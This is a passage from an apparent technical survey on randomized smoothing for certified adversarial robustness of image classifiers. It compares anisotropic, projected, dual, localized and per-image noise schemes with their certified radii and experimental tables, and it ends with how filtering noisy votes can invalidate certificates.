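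δ₁²/σ₁² + … + δ_d²/σ_d² < Φ⁻¹(p_A)².

Suppose the subject of an ImageNet picture covers a tenth of the coordinates and receives noise of σ = 0.25, while the background receives σ = 1. For an ℓ∞ attacker, the sum of divergences falls to 0.1 + 0.9/16, or about 16%, of its value with σ = 0.25 everywhere, as if the image had 23,520 coordinates instead of 150,528. If the votes stay at 0.9 and 0.1, the exact ℓ∞ radius rises from 0.21 to 0.53 grey levels.

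An ℓ2 attacker does best by putting the whole perturbation where the noise is weakest, and gains nothing by changing the background. The ℓ2 radius is therefore σ_min·Φ⁻¹(p_A), where σ_min is the smallest σ_i, and it stays at 0.32.

### Smoothing in a subspace

Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023), in *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness*, remove directions instead of single coordinates. They start from principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the training images vary most. For CIFAR-10 they keep 450 directions out of 3,072. The smoothed classifier then works in four steps:

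1. Project the image onto the 450 directions, which gives 450 numbers.
2. Add Gaussian noise to these numbers.
3. Rebuild a full-size image from the noisy numbers.
4. Classify it, and take a vote over many noisy copies.

The KL sum has 450 terms, one for each kept direction, because step 1 removes any part of the perturbation in the other 2,622 directions. The label is certified not to change whenever the part of δ inside the subspace has an ℓ2 length below the usual radius R. The certified region is a cylinder with radius R in the kept directions and no limit in the others.

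Projecting onto a subspace does not by itself enlarge either of the usual radii. An ℓ2 attacker can stay inside the subspace, so the ℓ2 radius is still R. An ℓ∞ attacker can brighten every coordinate by ε, a change of length ε√d. In photographs, overall brightness is close to the direction of greatest variation, so the projection preserves nearly all of that length. A subspace that avoided such directions could give a larger ℓ∞ radius, but for any 450-dimensional subspace, some pattern of +ε and −ε changes still has length at least ε√450 after projection.

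For this reason Pfrommer and colleagues measure the gain in volume. They count only the part of the cylinder that lies inside the cube of valid images, and prove that its volume is at least

(volume of a p-dimensional ball of radius R) × (1 − 2R − 2t)^(d−p),

where p is the number of kept directions. The number t depends on the image. Among all points with the same projection, it is the smallest possible value of the largest coordinate, measured from mid-grey. The formula holds for any radius up to the certified one, and the best choice is never above p(1 − 2t)/2d, or 0.073 for CIFAR-10, so the bound leaves out much of the cylinder.

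| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Median certified volume | SVHN accuracy | Median certified volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary smoothing | 87.8% | 10^−4377 | 92.6% | 10^−4280 |
| Projected smoothing | 85.8% | 10^−3175 | 91.4% | 10^−1578 |

SVHN consists of photographed house numbers, which compress well enough that 150 directions suffice. The exponents make the gains look larger than they are, because volume in 3,072 dimensions is a product of 3,072 lengths. A ball's volume would grow by a factor of 10^1202 if its radius grew 2.5 times. On SVHN, the equivalent factor for the radius is 7.6.

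Volume is also a poor guide to the worst case, since even an enormous region can have an adversarial image close to its centre. But the removed directions do matter in practice. Pfrommer and colleagues attacked an unprotected network using only low-variance directions. When allowed roughly four times the ℓ∞ limit, the attack succeeded about as often as ordinary PGD, and people could still easily recognize the images. Projected smoothing is immune to any perturbation that lies wholly in the directions it removes.

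The principal components need to be computed only once. Checking whether a given perturbation lies in the certified region takes one matrix multiplication. The volume bound requires solving a linear program for each image, which took 16 seconds on CIFAR-10 and needed too much memory for ImageNet.

### Two half-size images

Dual randomized smoothing splits the pixels of an image between two classifiers. Xia and colleagues divide the image into blocks of 2 by 2 pixels. One sub-image takes the two pixels on one diagonal of each block, and the other takes the remaining two. Each sub-image has d/2 coordinates, receives its own noise and goes to its own classifier. The smoothed classifier adds the two sets of vote shares and returns the label with the largest total.

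The KL sum splits into two separate sums, one for each half of the perturbation. If both classifiers give the winner a share of 0.9, an attacker who alters one half has to push its share below 0.1, which takes a shift of 2.56σ. Altering both halves is cheaper. Each then needs a shift of 1.28σ, and since the halves do not overlap, the total length is 1.28σ × √2 = 1.81σ. In general the certified ℓ2 radius is

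R = (σ/√2)·(Φ⁻¹(p_left) + Φ⁻¹(p_right)),

where p_left and p_right are the winner's two shares. For equal shares this is √2 times the ordinary radius.

The comparison assumes the same votes, but each classifier receives only half the pixels. In the earlier example of two classes that differ in a faint square mark, the boundary is 0.33 away and the best classifier gets 90% of noisy copies right at σ = 0.25. Each half contains half of the mark's pixels, so its boundary is only 0.23 away and the best classifier for that half gets 82% right. The formula then gives √2 × 0.25 × 0.92 = 0.33, the same radius as before. Dual smoothing increases the radius only when votes based on half the pixels are clearer than this calculation predicts.

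Real networks do seem to lose less. The table gives certified accuracy for networks trained with Gaussian noise. At each radius, each row shows the better result from two noise levels.

| Dataset and method | σ | No attack | ℓ2 radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 0.25, 0.5 | 76.2% | 42.4% | 22.2% | 9.9% | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, dual | 0.18, 0.36 | 83.4% | 50.2% | 24.7% | 10.5% | 0 |
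| CIFAR-10, dual | 0.25, 0.5 | 78.1% | 48.7% | 24.5% | 12.9% | 4.6% |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 0.25, 0.5 | 67.0% | 48.4% | 38.0% | 28.4% | 0 |
| ImageNet, dual | 0.18, 0.36 | 70.6% | 52.0% | 38.4% | 25.4% | 0 |
| ImageNet, dual | 0.25, 0.5 | 67.6% | 49.6% | 35.6% | 29.8% | 21.0% |

Some of the improvement may come from voting with two networks instead of one. Ordinary smoothing scores zero at radius 2 because of the choice of noise levels. The sampling limit is 3.8σ, which at σ = 0.5 is 1.9, just short of 2. At σ = 1, ordinary smoothing certifies ImageNet images at radius 2.

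Xia and colleagues report larger gains with a diffusion model as denoiser, 7.2 percentage points on ImageNet and 10.1 on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5. The proof does not cover these gains, because they recombine the two noisy halves before denoising, which makes each classifier's input depend on both halves of the perturbation. They argue that the perturbation hardly affects the denoiser, but that argument is not enough for a certificate. For equal shares, the standard proof supports a radius smaller by a factor of √2.

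The method does not change how the radius scales with d. Xia and colleagues describe their upper limit as proportional to 1/√m + 1/√n, where m and n are the sizes of the two halves. For equal halves this is 2√2/√d, so the limit still scales as 1/√d. Certification requires two network runs per noisy copy.

### A noise pattern for each output

Some networks make many predictions at once, such as image segmentation networks, which label every pixel as road, person, sky and so on. *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2022) uses a different noise pattern for each part of the output. To label one region of the picture, it adds weak noise there and stronger noise farther away, where the pixels have less effect on the labels.

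Each label has its own weighted sum, with small σ_i near its own region, but the attacker has to choose one perturbation for all the labels. Suppose there are 15 regions, each label has a share of 0.9, and σ_i is 0.15 in the label's own region and 1 elsewhere. Changing one region's label takes an ℓ2 perturbation of at least 0.19. Changing all 15 takes at least 0.65, because perturbing one region adds little to the other labels' sums. Certifying each label separately would not rule out all 15 changing at 0.19.

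To calculate the combined guarantee, Schuchardt and colleagues treat the squared shifts as a budget that the attacker allocates across the image. An integer program finds the largest number of labels that any single allocation could change. Grouping pixels that share a noise level keeps the program small for images of any size, and a simpler linear version gives a valid but slightly weaker guarantee.

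The experiment used 100 photographs from Pascal-VOC, a segmentation dataset, at half their original size. With noise between 0.15 and 1, separate certificates reached an ℓ2 radius of 0.45, and the combined certificate reached 1.15. In another comparison, localized noise gave a slightly larger average radius than equal noise (0.25 against 0.24) and raised the overlap between predicted and correct regions by 6.1 percentage points.

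Localized noise takes a lot of computation. A grid of 15 regions needs 15 sets of noisy images, or 153,600 images in total. When Schuchardt and colleagues let the equal-noise method use as many, it did better than localized noise over most of the range, and localized noise kept its advantage only for some of the most accurate models.

They also handle binary data, where the noise flips each coordinate with its own probability. The earlier exact method of grouping outcomes becomes impractical, since its running time grows exponentially with the number of different flip probabilities. Schuchardt and colleagues turn to the order-2 Rényi divergence, which adds across coordinates and so takes time proportional to d. They also replace votes with the network's confidence scores. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a label is safe if

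χ² < (μ − ½)²/v,

where μ is the average score and v its variance. For plain votes with a share of 0.9, v is 0.09 and the budget is ln(1 + 0.16/0.09) = 1.02, the same as before. If the scores have the same average but a variance of only 0.04, the budget rises to 1.61.

### Choosing the noise for each image

The best noise pattern also differs between images, so *ANCER* (Eiras, Alfarra and colleagues, 2021) searches for it separately at each test image. The search starts from the best equal noise level and adjusts all the σ_i over 100 optimization steps, estimating the votes from 100 noisy copies at each step. It aims to maximize the certified volume, which is proportional to the product of all the σ_i. A constraint keeps the ℓ2 radius, set by the smallest σ_i, at least as large as the best radius with equal noise.

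For networks trained with Cohen and colleagues' method, the reported certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 was 51% with fixed noise, 62% with equal noise across dimensions at the best level for each image, and 77% with unequal noise. On ImageNet at radius 1, the figures were 41%, 46% and 62%. Searching for the best noise increased the time per ImageNet image from 110 to 147 seconds.

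These certificates have a gap. The proof compares two noisy images with the same noise, but an altered image would go through its own search and could receive different noise. Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2022) show how costly even a small difference is. If the original image receives noise σ₀ in every coordinate and the altered one σ₁, the KL sum is

‖δ‖²/2σ₀² + (d/2)·(σ₁²/σ₀² − 1 − ln(σ₁²/σ₀²)).

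The second term is proportional to d and remains even when δ is zero. With σ₀ = 1 and σ₁ = 0.8, each coordinate adds ½(0.64 − 1 − ln 0.64) = 0.043. A winning share of 0.99 has a KL budget of 1.61, so 37 coordinates fit within it and 38 do not. The exact test does not fail until there are 64 coordinates, but even an MNIST image of a handwritten digit has 784.

The length of the noise reveals its strength, σ. In d dimensions, the length is σ√d with a relative error of about 1/√(2d), or 1.3% for CIFAR-10. An observer can therefore detect a change of a few per cent in σ from a single noisy image, and a classifier could react to it.

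Súkeník and colleagues prove that when σ₁ is below σ₀, no certificate is possible once the second term exceeds ln(1/(1 − p_A)). Even if p_A is 0.99993, the highest value that 100,000 samples can establish, σ may fall by at most 5.5% on CIFAR-10 and 0.7% on ImageNet images of 256 by 256 pixels. At p_A = 0.9, the limits are 2.7% and 0.3%. These limits are looser than the exact test, which at p_A = 0.9 on CIFAR-10 fails when σ falls by 1.6%.

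Eiras and colleagues close the gap with a memory that stores certified images and the regions around them. The system checks every new image against this memory, and in the reported results it abstains whenever two regions overlap. Pfrommer and colleagues object that the classifier now depends on the order in which images arrive, which makes it unclear what is certified. If the altered image comes first, no stored region protects it. Running time also grows with the number of stored images, and Eiras and colleagues recommend the method for offline use.

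Súkeník and colleagues take another route and let σ vary slowly by design. Their σ grows with the image's average distance from its 20 nearest training images, and the formula guarantees that an ℓ2 move of length R changes σ by a factor of at most e^(sR), where s is a rate they choose. For small changes, the KL radius is then smaller than with constant noise by a factor of

√(1 + 2σ²ds²).

With s = 0.01 and σ = 0.25, the loss is 2% on CIFAR-10 but 41% on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 loss grows to 7% at σ = 0.5.

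In experiments on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, the method certified more images than constant noise at σ = 0.12 and 0.25 and generally fewer at σ = 0.5. It helped most at large radii, because some images received more noise, which raised the maximum radius that sampling could certify for them. Accuracy without an attack did not change significantly. On ImageNet, the exact calculation was numerically unstable.

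### Finding the relevant pixels first

Lyu and colleagues adapt the noise to the image without this penalty. Their method divides the noise budget between two looks at the picture:

1. Add noise σ₁ to the image. From this noisy copy, a network computes a mask, a weight between 0 and 1 for every pixel.
2. Multiply the original image by the mask and add fresh noise. If the mask keeps m of the d coordinates, the new noise has standard deviation σ₂√(m/d).
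3. Average the two noisy images, giving more weight to the more precise one at each pixel, and classify the result.

The noise level in step 2 depends on the image only through the noisy copy from step 1. For any given copy, the original and altered images therefore receive the same mask and noise level, so the term that grows with d at zero shift does not arise.

An ℓ∞ attacker can shift only m coordinates in step 2, which adds

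m·ε²/(2σ₂²m/d) = dε²/2σ₂²

to the KL sum. Step 1 adds dε²/2σ₁². The total equals that of ordinary smoothing with noise σ if 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂² = 1/σ², and Lyu and colleagues set both σ₁ and σ₂ to √2σ. The exact certificate, which they derive from f-differential privacy, is also the usual formula with this σ.

The mask thus makes the relevant pixels clearer without changing the sum. If it keeps a ninth of the coordinates, the noise in step 2 is 0.47σ, and averaging with step 1 reduces it to 0.45σ. If it keeps every coordinate, the average has noise σ, as in ordinary smoothing, so the extra step does not reduce the certified radius.

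This works only for ℓ∞. An ℓ2 attacker can put the whole perturbation into the pixels the mask keeps, so the noise there could not be reduced.

To increase d while keeping the task the same, Lyu and colleagues pasted CIFAR-10 images at random positions along the edges of larger, irrelevant photographs. In their CelebA test, the classifier predicts whether a person's mouth is slightly open in 160 by 160 pixel face photographs where the mouth's position varies. Rows with a radius of 0 give accuracy without an attack.

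| Test | σ | ℓ∞ radius (grey levels) | Ordinary smoothing | With adaptive mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no background | 1 | 0 | 48.0% | 49.3% |
| CIFAR-10 on a 96 by 96 background | 1 | 0 | 33.8% | 56.3% |
| CelebA | 0.25 | 0.5 | 68.3% | 84.7% |
| CelebA | 0.5 | 1.0 | 45.0% | 79.3% |
| CelebA | 1 | 2.0 | 21.3% | 49.3% |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 0.26 | 48.9% | 50.5% |
| ImageNet | 1 | 1.3 | 21.7% | 23.1% |

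The gain is largest when only a small part of the image determines the answer. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, it is under two percentage points. Using the same mask for every image did not help much on CelebA. The mouth can be almost anywhere, so training produced a mask that kept nearly everything.

Noise that depends directly on the image did poorly in the background test. At σ = 1, the accuracy of Súkeník and colleagues' method fell from 44.6% on plain CIFAR-10 images to 10.4% on the 96 by 96 background, about the level of guessing. The adaptive mask roughly doubles the certification time, from 12 to 26 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image.

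### Discarding noisy copies

Discarding the noisy copies that are hardest to classify, and counting votes only among the rest, can invalidate the usual radius formula. Khilji and colleagues trace the problem to a label's share of the surviving votes, which is the probability that a copy survives and has that label, divided by the probability that it survives. The Gaussian proof limits how fast the numerator can change as the image is altered, but the formula ignores that the denominator changes too.

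For example, suppose that in one dimension with σ = 1, a classifier returns "left" for negative values and "right" for positive ones, and the filter keeps only confident copies, those below −1 or above 1. For an input at −0.1, 18.4% of all copies fall below −1 and 13.6% fall above 1, so "left" gets 57.6% of the remaining votes. The usual formula then gives a radius of 0.19, but the label changes at a distance of 0.10. No correction based only on the remaining votes can work for every filter, because a filter can be chosen to give the same vote share arbitrarily close to a change of label.

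There are three ways to obtain a valid certificate:

- If the retained set is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, the usual formula remains correct. The filter in the example keeps two separate pieces, so it does not qualify.
- If the variance of the surviving noise is at most Λσ² in every direction, a Rényi certificate holds, with the usual Rényi radius divided by √Λ. The limit must apply around every centre the proof uses, so measuring it at the original image is not enough.
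- For any fixed filter, the usual formula is valid if discarded copies stay in the denominator. In the example this means using 18.4% and 13.6%, which gives exactly 0.10.

Khilji and colleagues compared the last two on 2,000 images from CIFAR-10.2, a newer test set with the same ten classes. Their filter keeps a noisy copy if its position along one chosen direction falls in either of two narrow bands. The region formed by the two bands is not convex, but the variance of the remaining noise never exceeds σ². The table shows how many images each method classified correctly and certified at σ = 0.25.

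| Method | ℓ2 radius 0.2 | ℓ2 radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Filter, Rényi certificate with the variance limit | 892 | 381 |
| Filter, discarded copies in the denominator | 725 | 0 |
| No filter | 948 | 529 |

The Rényi certificate is clearly better for the filtered classifier, but removing the filter is better still.

Khilji and colleagues found the same with AuditVotes, a published defence that keeps only copies on which the network is more than 90% confident. Applying the usual formula to the surviving votes suggests that 60% of CIFAR-10 test images are safe at radius 0.5. A valid certificate for the same classifier covers 32%, and ordinary smoothing without the filter covers 39%. In a sample of 128 images, they confirmed that the label changes for 12 of them within the radius that is safe according to the formula.
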